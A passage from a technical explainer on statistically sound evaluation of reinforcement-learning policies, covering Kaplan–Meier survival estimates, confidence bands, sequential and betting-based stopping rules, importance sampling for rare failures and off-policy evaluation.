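
$$\prod_{j=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

Suppose an evaluator tests a robot in 100 episodes with a limit of 500 steps and 100 with a limit of 1,000. In each group, ten episodes end in a fall during the first 500 steps. The shorter limit then stops 90 episodes, and nine of the 90 that continue end in a fall before step 1,000. The robot survives the first 500 steps in 180 of 200 episodes and the next 500 in 81 of 90, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the probability of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Counting the 90 stopped episodes as successes would give 0.855, and discarding them would give 0.74. Using only the longer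 episodes also gives 0.81, but ignores the shorter ones' data on the first 500 steps.

When simulators run in parallel, keeping the first hundred episodes to finish favours short ones. The method also avoids this bias, because the evaluator can stop all the simulators at a time fixed in advance and record the unfinished episodes as truncated.

Kaplan–Meier assumes that the time at which an episode is stopped gives no information about when it would have failed. Musta and Patilea note that assumptions of this kind can't generally be tested from the data. A time limit set beforehand satisfies the assumption. An operator who stops the robot whenever it starts to wobble violates it, and the survival estimate is then too high because the method treats the stopped robots as no more likely to fall than the others. A cautious evaluator counts such stops as failures.

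*PhAIL* makes a similar distinction when it measures how long real robots take to move objects between bins. It treats a timeout as truncation, because the robot might still have succeeded. It records the time to success as infinite if an object is lost or a safety stop occurs. Treating those cases as truncated would imply that the robot could still have succeeded, and would overstate the success rate.

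An evaluator can bound survival at a single horizon just by counting failures, provided no episode is cut off before that horizon. A band around the whole survival curve is needed when the horizon isn't fixed beforehand, or when readers will look up several horizons on a published graph. Statistical software usually draws a separate 95% interval at each time and joins the ends. Sachs, Brand and Gabriel (2022) tested this method in *Confidence bands in survival analysis*, using 1,000 simulated data sets of 200 survival times each, some of them truncated. The joined intervals contained the entire true curve in only 38.8% of the data sets.

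If all episodes have the same time limit H, the DKW inequality gives a valid confidence band for the survival curve at every horizon up to H. With 1,000 episodes, the one-sided lower band is 3.9 percentage points below the observed curve. If 20 of those episodes end in a fall, the band's lower bound on the probability of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.941, compared with 0.971 from a Clopper–Pearson bound for that horizon alone. For a policy that rarely fails, bounds at ten fixed horizons are usually a better choice. They also cover the horizons in between, because the survival curve never rises.

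Valid confidence bands are harder to obtain when episodes are cut off at different times. Sachs and colleagues describe several bands for Kaplan–Meier curves, including the Hall–Wellner and equal-precision bands, which at least two add-on packages for common statistical software can compute. These bands rely on large-sample approximations, so their coverage isn't guaranteed for a given number of episodes. *Hoeffding-Type and Bernstein-Type Inequalities for Right Censored Data* (2019) uses a version of the DKW inequality for Kaplan–Meier estimates that holds for finite samples, but its formula contains an additional constant.

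Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, construct a confidence band that is valid at every sample size if the distribution of the cut-off times is known. Someone testing a policy in simulation can meet this condition by drawing each episode's time limit from a chosen distribution.

### Episodes with no time limit

Some tasks have no step limit, so episode length has no known maximum. The DKW lower bound of Budde and colleagues still works because lengths cannot be negative. The evaluator replaces the longest fraction ε of the sampled lengths with zero and averages the result. At 95% confidence, with the two-sided ε, this sets to zero the longest 13.6% of 100 episodes or 1.4% of 10,000.

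If an episode runs so long that the evaluator has to stop it, they can use the number of steps completed so far as its length. This number is smaller than the full length, so using it can only lower the bound.

The DKW band also allows a fraction ε of episodes to be arbitrarily longer than any in the sample, so it gives no upper bound on the mean. The mean may even be infinite, as it is for the time to failure of a robot with any chance of never falling. A lower bound can show that a robot stays upright long enough, but showing that a delivery robot finishes quickly enough requires an upper bound.

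In Budde and colleagues' coupon problem with 15 coupons, the true mean is 12.82 draws. The lower bound was 10.08 after 100 runs and 11.82 after 1,000, so the gap shrank about 2.7-fold, from 2.74 to 1.00. Across their 44 test cases, which had between 100 and a million runs each, the gap shrank 2.6-fold on average for each tenfold increase in runs. At that average rate, making the gap ten times smaller takes about 250 times as many runs, compared with 100 times for an ordinary margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. An evaluator can't tell from the bound how close it is to the true mean.

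The median time to failure can have both a lower and an upper bound, even with a time limit, because extremely long episodes don't affect it. The robot with a failure chance of 0.001 per step has a median of 693 steps, so a test with a limit of 1,000 steps can bound its median on both sides but can't put an upper bound on its mean. Yoshida reports the median survival time for this kind of task.

### Does a long episode mean a good policy?

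For the walking robot, longer episodes are better. In the hill-climbing task, Gros and colleagues' policy always got the car up the hill, in 81 steps on average, so a shorter episode meant a faster climb. In their driving task, episodes lasted 32 steps on average. The car reached the goal in 84% of episodes and hit a wall in 8%, so a short episode could mean success or a crash.

Gros and colleagues' policy for crossing a grid with moving obstacles reached the goal in 49% of episodes, almost never collided, and had a mean episode length of 112 steps. If the other 51% of episodes all ran to the limit of 144 steps, the successful ones must have taken about 79 steps on average. The reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × steps/144, or about 0.51 for 79 steps, so the mean return should be about 0.49 × 0.51 = 0.25, which is what they measured.

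The figures therefore support the paper's conclusion that the low return comes from running out of time. Its inference that the agent often stands still is also plausible, but an agent that wandered safely without reaching the goal would produce the same numbers. Only the recorded positions could show which the agent did.

The policy for the Atari game Breakout played 10,000 games with no step limit, which lasted 26,484 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 15,207. Given these figures, Budde and colleagues' lower bound on the mean length would be at least 24,360 steps, however the individual lengths were distributed. Despite the long games, the agent scored only 26 out of a possible 864 on average, and it lost the first of its five lives after an average of 259 steps. The later lives each lasted about 25 times as long as the first on average, possibly because the agent often failed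 to launch the next ball, which the player has to do in this game.

For Ant, the spread of episode lengths is more informative than the mean. The mean was 780 steps and the standard deviation 326, and Gros and colleagues conclude that the robot sometimes fails quickly. With a limit of 1,000 steps, this mean and standard deviation imply that at least 31% of the sampled episodes ended early and that some lasted fewer than 300 steps.

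A constant failure rate of about 0.0005 per step would give the same mean episode length and a standard deviation of 323, so the mean and standard deviation don't show that falls are concentrated near the start. At that rate, about 5% of episodes would end within 100 steps, and 41% before the limit. A survival curve drawn from the same episodes would distinguish a robot that is unstable only at the start from one that can fall at any moment, and the two need different repairs.

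## How many episodes are needed, and when may testing stop?

An evaluator can fix the number of episodes and report the resulting margin of error, or fix the margin and run episodes until the interval is narrow enough. Fixing the number suits a fixed budget, but it can require more episodes than necessary. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) gives the example of Libratus, a poker program that played 120,000 hands against professionals over 20 days. The organisers had fixed the number of hands beforehand, so the match had to continue to the end even if the result became clear early.

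A margin can be absolute or relative. An absolute margin of 0.01 means that the interval extends at most 0.01 on either side of its midpoint. A relative margin of 5%, the default in Gros and colleagues' tool PyDSMC, means that it extends at most 5% of the midpoint. Relative margins suit returns, because the scale of rewards differs from task to task, but they can mislead when applied to probabilities. Suppose the walking robot falls in one episode out of 1,000. A 5% relative margin on its survival probability is an absolute margin of about 0.05, which is too wide to distinguish this robot from one that falls fifty times as often. For its failure probability, the same relative margin is only 0.00005 in absolute terms and takes about 1.5 million episodes to achieve. If the true mean is zero, no number of episodes achieves a relative margin.

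### Stopping when the result looks good

To show with 95% confidence that the robot's failure probability is at most 1%, the evaluator needs 299 episodes with no falls, 473 with at most one fall, 628 with at most two or 773 with at most three. Each plan is valid if the evaluator chooses it before testing begins.

Suppose the evaluator starts with the first plan and moves to the next whenever the robot falls too often. A robot with a failure probability just above 1% should fail the test, but it has a 5.0% chance of passing at 299 episodes. The chance that it has passed rises to 7.6% by 473 episodes, 9.3% by 628 and 10.7% by 773, so three extensions more than double the error rate.

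The chance that at least one interval excludes the true value keeps rising as testing is extended. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, using the law of the iterated logarithm. This theorem states that, as testing continues, the average of $n$ independent results differs from the true mean by more than any fixed multiple of $1/\sqrt n$ infinitely often. The margin of an ordinary confidence interval is such a multiple, so an evaluator who never stops testing will eventually see an interval that excludes the true value. Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier work on a related problem, in which software estimates a system's transition probabilities and looks for the best policy, wrongly relies on ordinary intervals during repeated checks. They conclude that this mistake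 invalidates the published correctness proofs.

Li and colleagues simulated a leaderboard of poker agents. When entrants watched an ordinary confidence interval and stopped testing as soon as it favoured them, 61% of agents with no real advantage appeared to have one.

### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

An evaluator who stops at a chosen interval width isn't waiting for a particular answer, but the interval's coverage can still fall below the stated level. The Chow–Robbins rule computes the textbook normal interval after every episode and stops once its margin is small enough. Chow and Robbins proved that this shortfall disappears as the target margin shrinks towards zero.

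This stopping rule loses the interval's guarantee because the interval's width depends on the same data as the estimate. If the first few episodes all succeed, the normal interval has zero width, and the rule stops immediately unless the evaluator has set a minimum number of episodes. PyDSMC's reported episode counts are all multiples of 1,000, which suggests that it checks the width only once every 1,000 episodes. Checking less often reduces the risk of error but doesn't restore the guarantee.

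Clopper–Pearson intervals, which Uppaal SMC uses in this way, don't solve the problem. Budde and colleagues calculated the coverage of this "sequential Clopper–Pearson" method for 90% intervals with a target margin of 0.05 and found that it was below 90% for some failure probabilities.

With the same settings, a test with no failures in the first 29 episodes stops there, because its interval, from 0 to 0.098, is narrow enough. A test with one failure in the first 29 episodes and none in the next 16 stops at episode 45, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.101. If the policy's true failure probability is 0.102, both intervals lie below it. The first outcome then has a probability of 4.4% and the second 2.6%, so the upper end is too low 7.0% of the time, while the limit for a 90% interval is 5%. A test with a fixed length of either 29 or 45 episodes would have stayed within that limit. The sequential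 test exceeds it because it can stop early after either of two lucky outcomes.

### Calculating the number in advance

The simplest sound solution is to work out, before the test, how many episodes would be enough in the worst case, and then run them all. For a survival probability, where the worst case is one half, a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of ±0.01 takes 9,701 episodes. For returns with a known range, solving Hoeffding's margin for n gives

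$$n\ge\frac{(b-a)^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating the walking robot's mean return to within 10 points out of 1,000 takes 18,445 episodes. The tighter DKW bound doesn't reduce this number, because its worst case is the same as Hoeffding's.

A two-stage test avoids planning for a worst case that is plainly false. The evaluator first uses part of the permitted error on a rough estimate, then plans the second stage for the worst value that is still plausible. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pilot episodes end in a fall. Using 1% of the permitted 5% error on the pilot gives an upper bound of 0.033 on the failure probability. At that failure probability, about 1,450 new episodes give a margin of 0.01 at the remaining 4% error rate. The total is about 2,450 episodes, a quarter of the number for a single stage. If more than 3.3% of second-stage episodes end in a fall, the final interval is slightly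 wider than planned but still valid.

Budde and colleagues recommend considering this approach. They also describe a method by Frey that allows a check after every episode. It uses a stricter confidence level for each check, chosen so that the whole procedure has the stated coverage. Finding that level becomes very hard somewhere between 100 and 1,000 episodes.

### Wald's ratio test

Sometimes the evaluator needs a decision and not an estimate. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, compares two candidate failure probabilities and keeps a running score of which one fits the results better. Suppose the candidates are 1% and 2%, with a permitted error of 5% on each side. After n episodes with K failures, the score is the logarithm of how much likelier the results are under 2% than under 1%:

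$$S_n=K\ln\frac{0.02}{0.01}+(n-K)\ln\frac{0.98}{0.99}.$$

Each failure adds 0.693 to the score, and each clean episode subtracts about 0.0102. The test accepts a failure rate of 1% when the score falls to −ln(0.95/0.05) = −2.94 and accepts 2% when it rises to +2.94. It accepts 1% after roughly 290 clean episodes if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 68 to that number. It accepts 2% if five failures occur within the first 56 episodes.

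A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 1,570 episodes. For the sequential test, Wald's approximation gives an average of 850 episodes if the failure probability is 1% and 680 if it is 2%. The approximation ignores how far the last result carries the score past the boundary. The average is highest, at about 1,230, for policies with failure probabilities between these two values, and a single test has no upper limit on its length.

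The boundaries are also slightly approximate, so one of the two error rates can reach 5.3%, although their sum never exceeds 10%. Using ±ln 20 instead keeps both error rates at or below 5% and requires 296 clean episodes.

The range between the two candidates is called the indifference region, and the test may give either answer there. About half of all tests accept a policy that fails 1.44% of the time. Budde and colleagues regard the test as sound if the evaluator treats this region as the margin of error. Acceptance is therefore good evidence that the failure probability is below 2%, but it doesn't show that it is at most 1%. An evaluator who needs to show that it is at most 1% should set the higher candidate at 1% and the lower one at some smaller value.

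### Intervals that hold at every moment

A confidence sequence gives an interval $C_n$ after every episode, and all the intervals hold together:

$$\Pr(\mu\in C_n\text{ for every }n\ge1)\ge1-\delta.$$

The evaluator can check the results as often as they like, stop for any reason, or resume a test that seemed finished. The guarantee stays the same because it covers the intervals at all times together, including whenever the evaluator chooses to stop.

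The easiest way to build one is to divide the permitted error among all possible checks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives the n-th check an error rate of $\delta_n=6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$. These rates add up to exactly δ, because the sum of $1/n^2$ over all n is $\pi^2/6$. Substituting $\delta_n$ into Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}.$$

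For the walking robot, the margin after 1,000 episodes is 95 points, compared with 43 for a single planned check. Much of the difference is unnecessary, because the averages after 1,000 and 1,001 episodes are almost the same number, but the method allows for error in each as if they came from separate experiments.

### Betting against a candidate mean

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, avoid this waste by treating the whole test as one long game. Rescale the returns so that each $X_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and pick a candidate m for the true mean. A gambler who doubts that the mean is m starts with a capital of 1 and bets on every episode. After n episodes the capital is

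$$K_n(m)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(X_i-m)\bigr).$$

The gambler chooses the bet $\lambda_i$ before episode i, using only earlier results. A positive bet increases the capital when the return exceeds m, and a negative bet increases it when the return is below m. Bets must stay between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m so that the capital can't become negative.

If m is the true mean, $X_i-m$ is zero on average, so every bet is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. It is still 1 if the gambler quits on reaching 1/δ, because quitting a fair game early doesn't make it profitable. If the probability of reaching 1/δ were greater than δ, those cases alone would push the expected capital above 1. So the probability of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ, which is Ville's inequality.

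The evaluator therefore rejects a candidate m once the gambler's capital from betting against it reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for 95% confidence. The remaining candidates form the confidence sequence. The sequence is wrong only if the capital from betting against the true mean reaches 1/δ, so δ need not be divided among the infinitely many candidates. The episodes need not be independent, as long as each has the same expected return given all the earlier results.

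Wald's test is a special case. If $X_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, a bet of λ = −0.51 against a failure probability of 2% halves the capital after each failure and multiplies it by 1.0102 after each clean episode. These factors are the ratios in Wald's score with the sign reversed. The capital reaches 20 after 296 clean episodes. With the largest permitted bet, λ = −1.02, it reaches 20 after 149, the same number as a Clopper–Pearson test with no failures allowed. But this bet stakes all the capital on each episode, so a single failure bankrupts the gambler.

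The method also works for returns. Take again the robot that completes 980 of 1,000 episodes and falls after 500 steps in the other 20, for an average return of 990. Suppose the evaluator decided beforehand to bet λ = 0.5 throughout. Against a candidate mean of 982.5, each full episode multiplies the capital by 1.00875 and each fall by 0.759. The final capital is

$$1.00875^{980}\times0.75875^{20}\approx20.4,$$

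so the evaluator can reject 982.5 and every lower value. The lower bound is 7.5 points below the average, compared with 14.6 for empirical Bernstein and 38.7 for Hoeffding. Those two bounds hold only if the evaluator planned 1,000 episodes in advance, while the betting bound would hold at any stopping point.

A constant bet suits only a certain range of sample sizes. With λ = 0.5, the lower bound would settle at about 988.5, below the true mean of 990, if the robot kept falling at the same rate. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas therefore shrink the bets as the test goes on and make them larger when the observed variance is small. For a two-sided interval, they split the capital between a gambler who bets that the mean is higher than m and one who bets that it is lower. The interval is still valid if the bets are poorly chosen, but it is wider.

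### How narrow betting intervals are

When the evaluator fixes a large number of episodes, n, in advance, each method's 95% margin is close to a constant divided by √n, so the methods are easy to compare. The constant is 1.36 times the range for Hoeffding's inequality, 2.96 standard deviations for Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound, and 2.72 standard deviations for the betting interval of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. The advantage of the last two over Hoeffding therefore depends on the spread of the returns. The Breakout scores have a standard deviation of 1.8% of the range, so with enough episodes the betting interval would be 28 times narrower than Hoeffding's, but only 8% narrower than the empirical Bernstein interval. The gain over empirical Bernstein is larger in small samples, as in the robot example, because the betting interval does not need a separate allowance for the range.

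The unsound normal interval has a constant of 1.96, so the betting interval still needed almost twice as many episodes for the same margin. *STaR-Bets* (2025) recalculates the bet after every episode from how much capital the gambler still needs and how many episodes are left, so a gambler who has fallen behind bets more. This narrows the betting interval in experiments, but it is still wider than the normal interval in the limit.

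In *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) attribute the inefficiency to STaR's use of part of its permitted error on runs that look extreme halfway through and then return to normal. The best test for a fixed number of episodes uses only the final average. They therefore start from that test, calculate at each moment the probability that it will end in rejection, and choose bets that make the capital follow this probability. They prove that the resulting interval is sound at any sample size and that its constant is 1.96 when episodes are independent and identically distributed.

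In simulations of nine distributions, 99% intervals from a million observations were within 0.81% of the normal limit. With fewer observations, the interval was often wider than Gaffke's older interval, which is valid only if the observations are independent. A version that adds a random number to the final decision is narrower still, but two evaluators with the same data could report different intervals.

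These newer methods require choosing the number of episodes in advance. For tests that may stop at any time, Kueffner and colleagues compared several confidence sequences and needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best software. Part of that gain comes from a new way of searching for the best policy, so the gain doesn't carry over directly to testing a single fixed policy. *Beyond Binary Success* reports that a sequential test designed to decide which of two policies is better needs fewer trials than the betting sequence.

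A wide range of possible returns also limits how early a test can stop. Li and colleagues used a confidence sequence of the empirical Bernstein type, also from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, in which no bet may exceed one half. If returns lie between −B and B, its margin after n episodes can't be smaller than

$$\frac{4B\ln(2/\delta)}{n},$$

even if every return is identical. For the walking robot, a margin of 10 points takes at least 738 episodes. With the range of 20,000 that GS and colleagues assumed for their navigation task, a margin of one point would take at least 148,000.

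In the poker data, which covered 71,439 hands, a technique that removes much of the luck from each hand reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. With an approximate confidence sequence, valid only in the limit of many hands, the raw results required 74 times as many hands as the corrected ones. With the sound sequence, they required only 1.37 times as many, because the declared range, not the variance, determined when testing could stop. Li and colleagues suggest using the approximate sequence for screening and the sound one for certification. They also recommend publishing every result up to the stopping point, along with the stopping rule, confidence level and declared range, so that others can recompute the interval.

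### What soundness costs in episodes

For sound estimates with a relative margin, Gros and colleagues use EBStop, a method from 2008. It computes an empirical Bernstein interval as the episodes arrive and stops when the interval is narrow enough relative to the mean. In its original form, the margin after n episodes is

$$s_n\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3/\delta_n)}{n}}+\frac{3(b-a)\ln(3/\delta_n)}{n},$$

where $s_n$ is the standard deviation so far and the error rates $\delta_n$ add up to at most δ. The early stop is therefore sound, but the logarithm grows as the test continues.

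For the policy that crosses a grid with moving obstacles, EBStop took 249,000 episodes to estimate the mean discounted return to within 2.5%. The mean was 0.14 and the standard deviation 0.21, so the margin had to be about 0.0035. The next table compares this with how many episodes other methods would need for the same margin, calculated from that mean and standard deviation. The figures for the two betting intervals are large-sample approximations.

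| Method | Sound | Number of episodes fixed | Episodes for ±0.0035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal interval | no | in advance | 14,000 |
| Betting, 2026 version | yes | in advance | 14,000 |
| Betting, 2020 version | yes | in advance | 27,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | yes | in advance | 42,500 |
| EBStop | yes | during the test | 249,000 |
| Hoeffding | yes | in advance | 602,000 |

EBStop needed about 18 times as many episodes as the normal interval. A factor of three comes from using a sound interval, the empirical Bernstein, instead of the normal one, and the newest betting interval almost eliminates this factor. The remaining factor of six comes from not knowing the mean and standard deviation beforehand. A two-stage test could probably remove much of that factor of six, because a pilot of a few thousand episodes would give rough estimates of both.

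The published results for the same policy also include much smaller numbers, such as 1,000 episodes for the mean episode length with Student's t. The 249-fold difference between this figure and 249,000 reflects the quantity being estimated as well as the soundness of the method. The standard deviation of episode length is 37% of its mean, while that of the discounted return is 150% of its mean, so the return would need about 16 times as many episodes even if both estimates used Student's t.

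Estimating the probability of reaching the goal to within an absolute margin of 0.025 took 2,000 episodes with the normal interval. A Clopper–Pearson interval, which is sound, needs fewer than 1,600 for the same margin.

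## What if failures are very rare, or the policy cannot be run?

The methods so far need episodes of the policy itself, and enough of them for failures to appear. If the failure probability is p, the standard error of the observed failure rate, as a fraction of p, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Here np is the expected number of failures, so a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If one episode in a million fails, collecting that many takes about 100 million episodes, or more than three years of computing at one episode per second.

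Sometimes the evaluator can't run the policy even once. A hospital won't try an unproven dosing policy on patients to see whether it harms them, though it may have thousands of records of how its doctors treated similar patients.

Importance sampling can help with both problems. The evaluator uses episodes from a different distribution, such as a harsher simulator or an older policy, and reweights their outcomes so that the average estimates how the policy being evaluated would perform under the original conditions.

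### How reweighting works

Let p(τ) be the probability of a trajectory τ under the conditions of interest, and q(τ) its probability under the conditions that produced the data. For any number f(τ) computed from the trajectory,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f]=\sum_\tau p(\tau)f(\tau)=\sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\,f(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_q[w f],\qquad w(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}.$$

A trajectory that is a thousand times as common in the data as under the conditions of interest counts as a thousandth of an observation. The average of the weighted outcomes is unbiased as long as q gives some probability to every trajectory that contributes to the original average.

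A trajectory's probability is a product of factors for the starting state, the policy's actions and the environment's responses. Factors that stay the same cancel in w, so the policy's factors cancel if the evaluator changes only the environment. In the hospital's case only the policy differs, so the hospital doesn't need to know the probability that a patient responds to a drug.

Suppose the simulator gives the walking robot one sideways push per episode. Its strength Z follows a standard normal distribution, and the robot falls if Z exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million episodes. The evaluator instead draws pushes from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, so half the episodes end in a fall. A push of strength z has the weight

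$$w(z)=\exp\!\left(-4.75\,z+\tfrac{4.75^2}{2}\right),$$

and a fall at z = 4.75 counts as roughly 1/80,000 of a fall. About 540 episodes now give a relative standard error of 10%, compared with 100 million before.

### Choosing the harsher conditions

The ideal distribution would contain only the episodes that end in failure, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal p, so a single episode would give p exactly. But sampling from this distribution requires already knowing p and where the failures are.

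The cross-entropy method looks for the closest approximation within a simple family of distributions. If push strength is normally distributed with a fixed spread, the best centre is the weighted average strength of the pushes that caused a fall. The first batch will contain no falls, so the evaluator temporarily uses an easier target, such as the 10% of episodes in which the robot leaned furthest. The evaluator then draws the next batch from a distribution centred on those pushes and repeats the process.

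If stronger pushes always make the robot lean further, the centre moves from 0 to about 1.76, then 3.32, 4.80 and 4.95. With 1,000 episodes per round, the search takes 4,000 episodes, and a few hundred new episodes then give the estimate.

Splitting leaves the environment unchanged and divides the path to failure into stages. The evaluator might set levels at increasing angles of lean, with a fall as the last one. Whenever an episode reaches a level, the simulator saves its state, and the evaluator starts several new runs from the saved states with fresh random disturbances. The estimate is the product of the success rates at each stage. If there are six stages and a run passes each with probability 0.1, the failure probability is

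$$0.1^6=10^{-6}.$$

With N runs per stage, the relative variance is about 6 × 9/N if the chance of reaching the next level doesn't depend much on which saved state a run starts from. A relative standard error of 10% then takes 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 partial episodes in all.

Both methods need a score that shows how close an episode came to failure. For a robot, the angle of lean may work. A score is harder to find for a software agent that might delete important data, an example from *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the ideal score would be the probability of eventual failure from the current point. At the start of an episode, that probability is what the evaluator wants to estimate.

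### Learning from weaker policies

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) could observe only whether or not an episode ended in failure. One of their policies controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling, and it typically failed once in 110,000 episodes. Training had taken 300,000 episodes, so collecting enough failures of the finished policy to fit a new distribution would have taken more episodes than training did.

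Instead, they used failures from training, when earlier versions of the policy fell more often. A neural network learned to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition. For the humanoid, this was the initial position of its joints. In a second task, a simulated car had to avoid hitting walls, and the starting condition was the shape of the track.

To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions and ran the policy from the one the network rated most dangerous. The median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 1,000 to 5 for the car, and from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid. The median speed-up across five policies per task was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid.

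Estimating the failure probability was harder. They sampled each starting condition in proportion to the square root of its predicted failure probability, then reweighted the outcomes to correct for this. The square root minimises the variance of the estimate when the same starting condition doesn't always lead to the same outcome. Getting within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time took 750 episodes for the car, compared with 11,000 by direct simulation, and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 510,000.

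These savings, 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for search, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to include every important kind of failure in the right proportion. Getting within a factor of three is also a loose target, which direct simulation meets after enough runs to expect about five failures.

Search has since worked on a commercial system, the planning software of a self-driving truck. Warner, Eddy and colleagues tested it in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), using a simulation where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. They added noise to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 ordinary simulations, the truck never crashed. They then trained two search methods for 1,000 episodes each and tested both on 300 more.

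In adaptive stress testing, a second reinforcement learning agent chooses the noise, and the truck crashed in 94.6% of test episodes. The other method trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise patterns found so far, and the truck crashed in 3.1%. These percentages measure how effective the searches are at causing crashes. The 2,000 crash-free simulations give a 95% upper bound of 0.15% on the truck's collision probability under the assumed noise, and neither search lowered that bound.

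The generative model may be a better starting point for an estimate than adaptive stress testing, even though it found fewer crashes. Warner and colleagues found that its failures were more varied and more probable, while adaptive stress testing tended to repeat a single pattern of failure.

### The failure mode that nobody sampled

Suppose an equally strong push from the other side, with Z below −4.75, also makes the walking robot fall. The true failure probability is then two in a million. An evaluator who draws pushes around +4.75 would draw one below −4.75 about once in $10^{21}$ episodes. The 540 episodes therefore give an estimate of about one in a million, half the true value, with a reported relative standard error of 10%.

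The estimator is still unbiased in theory, because a fall in the other direction would have a weight above $10^{14}$, but in practice nobody will ever sample one. A normal or bootstrap interval won't reflect the error either, because both are calculated from the sampled episodes. Splitting can also miss a type of fall. If a joint can lock and topple the robot without a gradual lean, runs that start from leaning robots may never include that failure.

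An evaluator can limit the weights by drawing a share ε of episodes from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/ε, so the sound methods for means with a known range apply. But with ε = 0.1, the evaluator needs about 30 million episodes to rule out an unknown failure mode that has a one-in-a-million probability, all without seeing it. That is ten times as many as direct simulation needs. Importance sampling saves episodes only if the evaluator already has good information about where failures occur.

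*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with a finite-sample guarantee, and observes that common failure searches usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates will often be too low if the network underestimates the risk of failure from some starting conditions. They suggest also running direct simulation and using its result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the computation, but it won't reveal a failure mode the network missed if that mode is too rare for direct simulation to find.

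A network that misses a danger can also affect training as well as testing. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict which bumps and hollows would make a simulated four-legged robot fail. Retraining the robot's policy on the dangerous terrain reduced its estimated failure probability from 3.58 to 1.47 in 10,000, based on about 120,000 reweighted episodes for each version. The harsher terrain produced at least 681 failures of the original policy, compared with the 43 or so that ordinary sampling would have produced in as many episodes.

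However, the same network chose the training terrain, decided during operation whether the old or the retrained policy should act, and chose the test terrain. If the network mistakes a dangerous kind of terrain for a harmless one, the robot gets little practice on it and the test rarely includes it.

He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. From 50 reweighted trials, they estimated that the failure probability fell from 11.15% to 3.72%, with a 95% interval of 1.3% to 6.6% for the improved version. The effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weight is spread, was

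$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=12.44.$$

At least one trial must therefore have carried 8% of the total weight. The weights should average about 1, so a failure in that trial would have added about eight percentage points to the estimate. The bootstrap interval comes from resampling the observed trials, so it can't reflect a failure that didn't happen.

### Rare actions by the policy itself

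In the examples so far, the environment causes the rare failures, but a policy that chooses its actions at random can also cause them. Yang and colleagues study language models, which generate text by randomly drawing one word or word fragment at a time. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces a rare output more often, sample from the copy, and weight each text by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

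They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities they could estimate independently. For one family of events with probabilities from one in ten million to one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training of the copy. With the smaller of their two models and 128 samples per estimate, the error for events rarer than one in ten million stayed within a factor of 16 in 95% of repeated runs. That is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to certify a precise limit.

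### Using another policy's episodes

Off-policy evaluation uses the same kind of weight, but the evaluator doesn't get to choose the distribution. The data come from an old policy $\pi_b$, and the question concerns a new policy $\pi_e$. The estimate of the new policy's mean return is

$$\hat J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n G_i\,w_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

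Small differences between the policies multiply, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 13,800. Since the weights average 1, most of the others must be small.

Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one chooses the first 55% of the time. The ratio is 1.1 for the first action and 0.9 for the second, so the average squared weight is $1.01^T$. That is 2.7 after 100 steps but about 21,000 after 1,000. A million logged episodes of 1,000 steps would be about as informative as 48 episodes run with the new policy.

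*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) nevertheless reports a bound that is both sound and useful. The task was a simplified version of the hill-climbing car problem, with 20 steps and returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In 100,000 episodes of the old policy, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality, by comparison, gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a mean that can't be negative, because the range was so wide.

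They solve this by replacing every weighted return above a cut-off c with c. As with clipped returns, a lower bound on the mean of the capped values is also a lower bound on the new policy's mean return. The empirical Bernstein bound then uses c instead of the full range.

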